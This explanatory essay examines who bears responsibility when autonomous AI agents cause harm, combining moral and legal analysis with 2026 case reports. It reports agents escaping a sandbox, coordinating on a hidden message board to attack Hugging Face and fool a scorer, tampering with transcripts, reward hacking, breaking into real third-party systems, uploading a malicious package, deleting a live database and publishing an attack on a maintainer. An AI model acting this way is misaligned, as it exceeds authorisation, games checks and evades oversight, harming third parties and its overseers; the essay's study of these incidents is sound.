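# Who is responsible when an autonomous AI agent causes harm: its designers, its operators or the agent itself

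## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on its own initiative?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a human approving each step. When an agent causes harm, who is responsible is a question for moral philosophy, civil law, criminal law and, for weapons, the law of war. The answers in these fields were developed for people who do harm themselves or get other people to do it, but an agent can do harm through an act that no human chose. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because a stranger had asked it to. The paper leaves open whether the owner, the stranger or the organisation that deployed the agent should be held responsible for the loss.

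The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy. On their account, a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency and a coding agent has a good deal more.

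### The parties

Suppose a technology company, the designer, trains an AI agent and sells access to it. A dental practice, the operator, connects the agent to its appointment calendar and decides what the agent may change. The practice's receptionist, the user, types requests to the agent. The victim is Mrs Lund, a patient who has an infected tooth and has never dealt with the agent. On Thursday afternoon the agent cancels her Friday appointment. She arrives to find no dentist free, the infection spreads, and she spends the weekend in hospital.

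One person can fill two of these roles (someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user), and several companies can share one. Sources also use different terms for the roles. In the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), the designer is a "provider" and the operator is a "deployer", while "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reserve "deployer" for firms in the middle of the chain, which adapt a general model to a particular use, and call the person at the end the "recipient".

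### From instruction to initiative

The agent could have come to cancel the appointment in at least five ways. Mrs Lund's weekend is the same in all of them.

1. A commanded act: the receptionist types "cancel Lund on Friday", and the agent does so.
2. A coded act: a programmer at the technology company has written a rule that cancels any appointment the patient has not confirmed by noon the day before. Mrs Lund has not confirmed, and the rule allows no other outcome.
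3. A delegated act: the receptionist asks for a Friday slot for a new patient. The calendar is full, and the agent makes room by cancelling Mrs Lund's appointment.
4. A trained act: the receptionist asks only for a list of Friday's appointments. During training the company had scored the agent on how many patients it fitted into a day, and this left it with a tendency to trade long appointments for short ones. The agent produces the list and also replaces Mrs Lund's long appointment with two openings for check-ups. Nobody at the company wanted an agent that does this.
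5. A forbidden act: the practice has instructed the agent never to cancel an appointment without asking a member of staff. The agent cancels Mrs Lund's without asking.

An agent acts on its own initiative when it does something that no human specifically told it to do. On this scale, initiative begins with the delegated act. The coded act doesn't qualify because the programmer, who had never heard of Mrs Lund, had settled in advance exactly what would happen to a patient in her position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how the common law is likely to handle new technology, drew a similar line in a draft of January 2026 that defined AI as "technology that is autonomous". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, "autonomous" there means producing outputs that nobody determined or programmed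 in advance.

People buy agents so that they can delegate tasks to them. Reed and colleagues separate "goal autonomy", which the human user keeps, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands over. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every manoeuvre. But the instruction "find a slot on Friday" leaves out nearly everything the receptionist cares about, including Mrs Lund's tooth. A human assistant would fill in most of that without thinking, but an agent might not.

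A modern agent's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions that programmers write line by line. A general learning algorithm extracts patterns from a very large body of data, and the designers then adjust the result by rewarding some outputs over others. The reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, including behaviour the designers never had in mind. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system meets the measured target of a task in a way its designers did not intend. Even a deliberate adjustment can produce a related trait they did not want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a release of ChatGPT because a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic and, as Chai and Railton add, less useful.

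The steps are not strictly separate. A forbidden act also has a source, usually a goal or a trained tendency that the prohibition failed to restrain. Calling the act "forbidden" means that a human had ruled it out beforehand, but does not identify that source. It can also be hard to tell a delegated act from a trained one after the fact. Asking the agent does not settle the question. A language model will readily produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

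Most published scales of autonomy measure how closely a human is involved, rather than the agent's initiative. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer (their "operator" is a user who stays in charge throughout). They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

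How closely an agent is supervised doesn't determine whether it acts on its own initiative. An agent that applies the confirmation rule all night with nobody watching has high autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, yet it performs only coded acts. An agent that checks in with the receptionist every few minutes can still do something forbidden between checks.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

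"Who is responsible for what happened to Mrs Lund?" is several questions in one, and they can have different answers.

One of them is who or what caused the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her. She would deserve blame if she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose. A machine can be a cause in the same sense as the stumbling scientist, and someone who says the agent was responsible for the cancellation may mean only that.

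Deserving blame for a harm takes more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They clearly helped cause the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are blameworthy. Owing compensation is different again, since the law can require payment from a party that did nothing wrong. Being open to punishment means that a penalty would be justified, whether or not anybody imposes one. The duty to prevent a repeat concerns the future, and the handbook chapter observes that a programmer who repairs a faulty system may prevent the next accident without anyone being punished for the last one.

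Suppose the cancellation was a trained act. The agent, the company that chose the training score and the practice that gave the agent power to cancel all helped cause it. An engineer who noticed the tendency in testing and released the agent anyway might be to blame. If no engineer noticed, or could have, perhaps nobody is. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to call for blame when nobody meets the conditions for it, and they dispute whether AI agents create such gaps. The practice might owe Mrs Lund money because it had agreed to treat her, and might then try to recover that money from the company. A prosecutor might find no one to charge. The company and the practice would share the duty to prevent a repeat, since the company can retrain the model and the practice can immediately withdraw the agent's permission to cancel.

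Had the receptionist commanded the cancellation, knowing about the infection, much more of this would land on her and her employer.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what blame requires, but most accounts share three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists them as a causal connection to the outcome that usually includes some control over it, an ability to know and consider the consequences, and freedom to choose. Discussions of AI focus mostly on control and knowledge. A person is to blame only if they had enough influence over what happened (the control condition) and knew, or could have known, what would happen (the knowledge condition).

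On many views, neither condition has to be met at the moment of the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes how philosophers "trace" blame back to an earlier time. For example, a pilot begins her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. She is still to blame if her ignorance is her own fault.

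Control is more contested. The handbook chapter argues that a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist is responsible, because the driver knew of the risk and chose to drive. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, whom the chapter opposes, hold that responsibility requires control over events once they are under way. This disagreement matters a great deal for agents. The dental practice had complete control over whether to switch the agent on but most likely had none when the agent cancelled the appointment.

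The control condition is hard to apply to learning systems because influence over their actions is divided among many parties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and can pass parts of the work to other agents. The designer influences general tendencies but isn't present for any particular act, the operator sets permissions, and the user supplies a sentence or two. Philosophers of computing call this the problem of many hands, an old problem that learning systems make worse. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports, and thought it hard to blame any single person. One staff member who ran the machine testified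 that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

Knowledge is similarly divided. Reed and colleagues argue that designers know their model's limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use it, while users know the use but may not know the failures. The firms between designers and users often have less technical skill than the designer, but they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs. In the dental case, anyone who knew both that the agent tended to pack calendars and that some appointments are urgent could have predicted the harm. The company might have known the first fact, and the practice certainly knew the second.

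What people can be expected to foresee also changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. His surprise was arguably an excuse then, but it would not be one now. Similarly, as agents become known for cancelling, deleting or buying things unasked, it may well become harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

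*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) finds a close parallel in tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for wrongs. According to the paper, courts rely on how much the user controls a system's output and how well the manufacturer can foresee its uses and harms, and they can generally allocate responsibility if at least one of these is strong. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot, revising as they go, has enough control to be responsible for errors in the contract. An agent that works unattended on a loosely stated goal can weaken both the user's control and the manufacturer's ability to foresee harm.

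### The legal terms

Five terms recur when lawyers discuss harm by AI agents. The everyday examples of the three kinds of liability come from Interface's 2025 policy brief, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*.

- Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a café owner leaves a cellar hatch open and a customer falls in.
- Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care was taken, so a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite despite every precaution.
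- Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, as when an electrical firm pays for a fire that its electrician's bad wiring started.
- Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state, such as intent or recklessness, that a crime requires.
- A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued.

Negligence includes a form of the knowledge condition, because a court will ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that type of harm. If strict liability applied to the dental agent, Mrs Lund would not have to prove what anyone at the practice or the company knew or ought to have known. A conviction for a crime of intent, by contrast, requires mens rea, meaning a mind that intended the result, and in the trained version of the story there may be no such mind.

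Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's wrong. The practice has put the agent to work much as it would an employee, but an AI agent is not a legal person in English law. The taskforce's draft therefore concluded that vicarious liability does not arise for what an AI does. If the receptionist wrongly ordered the cancellation, Mrs Lund could hold the practice liable for the receptionist's wrong. If the agent cancelled on its own initiative, she would need another basis for a claim, such as showing that the practice was careless in giving the agent access to the calendar.

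## What have agents done that nobody told them to do?

The best-documented cases of agents causing harm on their own initiative come from security tests that AI companies ran in 2026. In these tests a company asks an agent to break into a computer, so breaking into the wrong one is only a small departure from its task. The companies keep transcripts, which include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Models leave some of their reasoning out of this text, but it is the closest thing to a record of why an agent acted as it did.

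### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own.

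The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a piece of software with a security flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret code, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from assisting with attacks. It relied for protection on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another.

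OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but its general content is known from an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the prompt included instructions for each agent to use only the intended flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail.

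On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also got past the sandbox's controls and reached the internet, where they found working login details for Hugging Face accounts. By the afternoon of 11 July, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They reached 41 of the servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, and downloaded four private code repositories.

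Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

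The two investigations give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating, but they found that within hours of meeting on the board the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. The agents had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would still read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, that was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mostly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.

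The second account seems better supported, although an AI model did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. The scorer they were guarding against did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. On either account, the agents were pursuing the score OpenAI had set as their goal, but by means it had ruled out.

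### What OpenAI's staff knew and chose

OpenAI wrote that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That accurately describes the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI picked the target, and the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. But people at OpenAI had made many of the choices that led to the attack, and some of them had seen earlier signs of trouble.

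On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break through to the internet and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in a shared software service asking whether anybody had a file it needed, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

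On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. OpenAI's security team found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The team closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the end of the next day.

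Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the board existed or how much it mattered. Others at the company had known about it in late May.

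OpenAI's training had also made this sort of behaviour more likely. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, but its training records showed that it had also rewarded shortcuts. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its chain of thought it had briefly considered whether this was allowed, then wrote: "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular timestamp, which the site offered no way to set. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. Nobody at OpenAI wanted that result, but whether rewarding a behaviour can amount to ordering it is a separate question.

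OpenAI made further choices in setting up the test. It let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to turn to the board. The company was already monitoring the chain of thought in much of its other work, but not in this test. It later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had also left out ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which already existed in July. It later found that using them could cut the rate at which its models attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

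### What the agents wrote about permission

The agents generally knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test and found none. One agent called its actions "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

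In one exchange, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. A second agent, which had no more right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face than the first, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent responded in its chain of thought, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

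Some agents refused to take part. One read the board, judged the activity "clearly unethical" and left. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person outside the test, and the first agent dropped it. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

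Many agents aimed to hide what they had done, mostly from the scorer. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them as an experiment. Reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

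On the five-step scale, the attack was a forbidden act. OpenAI had delegated one kind of hacking, against one piece of software through one flaw, and its instructions excluded everything else. The attack came partly from that delegated goal and partly from trained tendencies. About a quarter of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour did so at least partly because another agent had given them a job. In a sense they were following instructions, but no human had told that agent to assign the job.

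OpenAI accepted responsibility in general terms, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed. It shut down the research model and paused some of its other training. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, and disclosed it in September with a much longer analysis. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious. All four incidents occurred in exercises built by an outside testing company, Irregular,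 in which the agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. "You have no internet access" describes the environment, in this case wrongly, but doesn't forbid anything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead. The four incidents are therefore better described as delegated acts than as forbidden ones, because the company had asked for a break-in without specifying the method or where to look. The models differed a good deal, though, in how they treated the evidence that something was wrong.

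Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag on the fictional target and searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name. The model described the website and its users as real in its chain of thought, but it still downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Anthropic later replayed the transcript and stopped at various points to question the model. The model said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission.

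Anthropic then reran parts of the attack, both unchanged and with small changes. In the unchanged reruns, the model took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those actions were read-only. A firm prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 would apparently have respected a refusal of permission, but it did not check whether it had permission.

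In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account, and at one point it was trying to find money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely scan new software. One of the systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

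Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real. In that case, it wrote, uploading the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that it was in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered. To test how reasonable that decision was, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence likely came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

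With stronger evidence, the model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but it did not change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message limiting the task to the named systems was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when that message came three turns earlier.

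In the third incident, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could now see was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet and broke into nearby machines, which it took for other contestants' targets. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic also replayed the incident from just after the model discovered that its target was gone, with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up every time.

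During a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, concluded that the task was now impossible and issued the command to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine, harvested login details and read one person's private information. Its chain of thought contained nothing about whether it was authorised to do this, and only about 1% of its reasoning dealt with the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the exercise.

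Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had been given false information and believed it. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It looked for a single root cause in their training and did not find one. Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline. The two explanations are compatible, but the second extends the fault from the people who set up the test to include the people who trained the models.

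The company wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits it to making repairs, but the "as if" leaves open how much of the fault was Irregular's. Sealing off the internet also does not deal with every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported separately in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

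### Meta and Google

Less is known about two similar cases. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given the model, Muse Spark, access to the internet. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. According to Willison (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

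If the prompts resembled Anthropic's, these too were delegated acts that went further than anyone intended, though this is hard to confirm without the prompts and the chains of thought. Both companies had used the same contractor and described a configuration error, but Meta attributed the error to the contractor, while Anthropic said that both sides could have caught it.

### Outside the laboratory

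Agents in ordinary use have also done damage that nobody asked for, and there are far fewer records to explain why. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, along with its most recent backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the incident. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in a test environment. To fix a problem with login details, it deleted a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

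Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, whereas in *Agents of Chaos* a stranger had. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken a rule against destructive commands. If that is true, it did something forbidden while pursuing a goal it had been given. But the agent wrote this afterwards, in answer to an angry question, so it is weaker evidence than a chain of thought recorded at the time. The human choices are easier to establish. Somebody had left the key in the file. Railway, the company that hosted the database, accepted a deletion made with that key without asking for confirmation, and it kept backups on the same volume as the data. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway later recovered the data.

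In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then researched his past work and published an article that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology.

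The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and said they had set it up to contribute to scientific software and blog about it, with very little supervision. They said they had neither asked for the article nor read it before it was published, but had given the agent a written personality with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. If this account is true, the article was a delegated act with a very loose brief, and the operator's choice of personality strongly influenced its tone. If the operator did ask for an attack on Shambaugh, it was a commanded act, and we can't tell from the article which it was.

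## Does being programmed to act count as being ordered to act?

Being programmed to act mostly does not count as being ordered to act. An order must be given to someone, and a program that carries out a fixed rule is not someone. A user's prompt to a modern agent is much closer to an order, while the tendencies an agent picks up in training are even less like one than a fixed rule is. But the absence of an order does not by itself settle who is responsible, because people can be responsible for a great deal that they never ordered.

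### What an order is

An order is a directive from someone with authority to a recipient who can understand it and could refuse. It must also be specific enough for people to tell afterwards whether the recipient obeyed.

Giving an order, unlike making a threat, requires authority. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that it would be misleading to say a gunman "gave an order" to a bank clerk, because the phrase suggests that he had some right to give one. A sergeant has such a right over a private, and a receptionist has a more limited one over an assistant whom the practice has told to help her.

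Ordering someone to act differs from merely causing them to act because the recipient of an order can understand it and refuse. Someone who pushes a man off a pier has not ordered him into the water. Because the recipient has a choice, the law can hold both the person who gave the order and the person who carried it out responsible for the act. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, describe soldiers' customary duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, which countries apply differently. An American soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, while German practice requires an order to be compatible with human dignity and of "use for service". Neither rule would make sense for a recipient that could not refuse.

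### Rules, prompts, goals and training

Being programmed to act does not count as being ordered to act, although programmers call the lines of a program "instructions" and "commands". The dental agent's rule of cancelling unconfirmed appointments is as specific as a strict order, but the programmer has power over the program, not authority, and the program does not understand what an appointment is and cannot refuse to cancel one. Writing the rule is more like setting a snare. A poacher does not order the snare to close on the fox, but nobody thinks this makes him less responsible for the fox's death.

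If an AI system can receive an order at all, it receives it through a prompt such as "cancel Lund on Friday", which names an act and a patient in ordinary language. Developers generally train agents to follow instructions from operators and users, and to put the operator's first when the two conflict, much like a chain of command. Philosophers dispute whether a language model understands anything, but the agent would do the same thing if the receptionist reworded her request, and it might ask which Mrs Lund she meant. Agents can also decline, and some of those that read the Hugging Face message board refused to take part in the attack.

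"Find a slot on Friday" is an order that sets a goal and leaves the means open. Between people, such an order usually covers the ordinary means. A manager who tells a driver to reach the airport by six has ordered the drive, but not the speeding. The same words can also amount to different orders depending on what the speaker knows. If the receptionist knows that Friday is full, she has come close to ordering a cancellation, though not of anyone in particular. If she thinks there are gaps, she has ordered a search.

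In training, nobody tells the agent what to do on a particular occasion, and the rewards may end up favouring behaviour that nobody ever put into words. Training a guard dog is similar. The handler spends months teaching it to bite when it hears a certain word, but he gives the order only when he says the word. If careless rewards have instead taught the dog to bite anyone in uniform, and it bites the postman, the handler gave no order, though his training made the dog behave that way.

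Designers can also deliberately train an agent to perform a particular act. If a company wanted its agents to break into competitors' systems and rewarded break-ins until they did, it would have chosen that conduct as surely as if it had programmed them to do it by hand. It would be responsible because it intended the break-ins, and it would matter little whether the training counted as an order.

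### Who makes the choice

The main argument for treating programming as ordering is that the programmer settles the conduct in advance. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that a weapon which selects its own targets is executing targeting rules that people gave it, not making decisions. On this view, whoever determined which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack made the decision to kill. Heller applies this even to behaviour that nobody foresaw, because the weapon still arrives at its response by a programmed method when the response itself isn't fixed in advance.

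A second argument starts from the fact that a tool cannot refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers. He was entitled to shoot but chose not to, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon would have fired if the man met its criteria. Shany and Shereshevsky accept, for the sake of argument, that such a weapon might follow the law better than soldiers do, but they still object to it because it removes the possibility that somebody will decide not to fire.

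They discuss only whether armies should use these weapons, but their argument also has an implication for responsibility. A soldier who receives an order may refuse it, whereas a fixed rule is carried out without a second person's decision, so its author shares the choice with nobody.

This argument applies less neatly to the agents of 2026, which sometimes refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon which imitated human restraint would weaken part of their case, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They add that its restraint would itself be programmed. Grimal and Pollard propose a military AI of roughly this kind. It would check every order against the law of war, look for signs that the person giving it was acting from revenge or self-preservation, and reject even a lawful order if it detected human error. Its designers would have chosen in advance which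 kinds of order it rejects, so they could hardly defend themselves afterwards by saying that the machine was free to refuse.

However, nobody who programs a weapon chooses its particular acts. Heller quotes the legal scholar Neha Jain, who argues that a weapon in an open environment will meet situations its rules do not cover and will adapt its methods, so it will make errors that its programmer cannot fully predict. Heller agrees, and accepts that no human is criminally responsible for an error that nobody could have expected. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a human has always decided. People who program a weapon to attack soldiers have decided that it will kill soldiers, but not that it will kill police officers it mistakes for soldiers.

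Programming an agent is even less like giving it an order when the agent learns its behavior through training. The author of a hand-written rule can read it and work out what it requires. A trained tendency may be one that nobody has noticed, and in reward hacking it may run against what the designers wanted. Because it is very hard to order something by accident, a tendency that designers caused by accident is hard to call an order. An officer whose radio message arrives garbled has not ordered what his troops then do, though he may be at fault for failing to check.

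For fixed rules, the two arguments show that the choice belongs to the programmer. If anything, calling that choice an order understates the programmer's responsibility, because someone who obeys an order is partly responsible for the result. For learned behaviour, the arguments mostly fail. The designers are responsible for how they chose to train the agent, how much they tested it and when they released it.

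### Ordering a war crime

Lawyers have argued about this most in connection with autonomous weapons. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, lists the ways a person can be guilty of a war crime. These include committing the crime alone, jointly with others or "through another person", as well as ordering it or helping with it.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined ordering as a person in a position of authority instructing another person to commit an offence. The person giving the order doesn't need formal rank but must be aware that a crime is substantially likely to follow. Committing a crime through another person means using a human being as a tool. An officer who tricks a driver into delivering a bomb commits the crime this way. The driver's innocence is no defence for the officer, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute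 applies whether or not the person used is criminally responsible.

Article 25 refers to another person in both cases, so the machine does not fit in the driver's place, and prosecutors do not need the comparison. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) treat a commander who launches an autonomous cyber weapon to kill civilians as a perpetrator, just as if he had used a rifle. The same applies if he launches it knowing that it will kill civilians in the ordinary course of events. If he tells a soldier to launch it, he has ordered the soldier, not the weapon, to commit a crime.

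Harm that nobody intended is the difficult case. When a weapon picks its own targets in a changing environment, Buchan and Tsagourias think it wrong to say that the commander intended a war crime or knew one would occur. They read the court's case law as excluding recklessness, the conscious taking of a serious risk. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, treats the question of whether recklessness is enough as still open. If it isn't, a commander who knowingly risked using an unreliable weapon is not guilty under Article 25 when it causes unintended harm.

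### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

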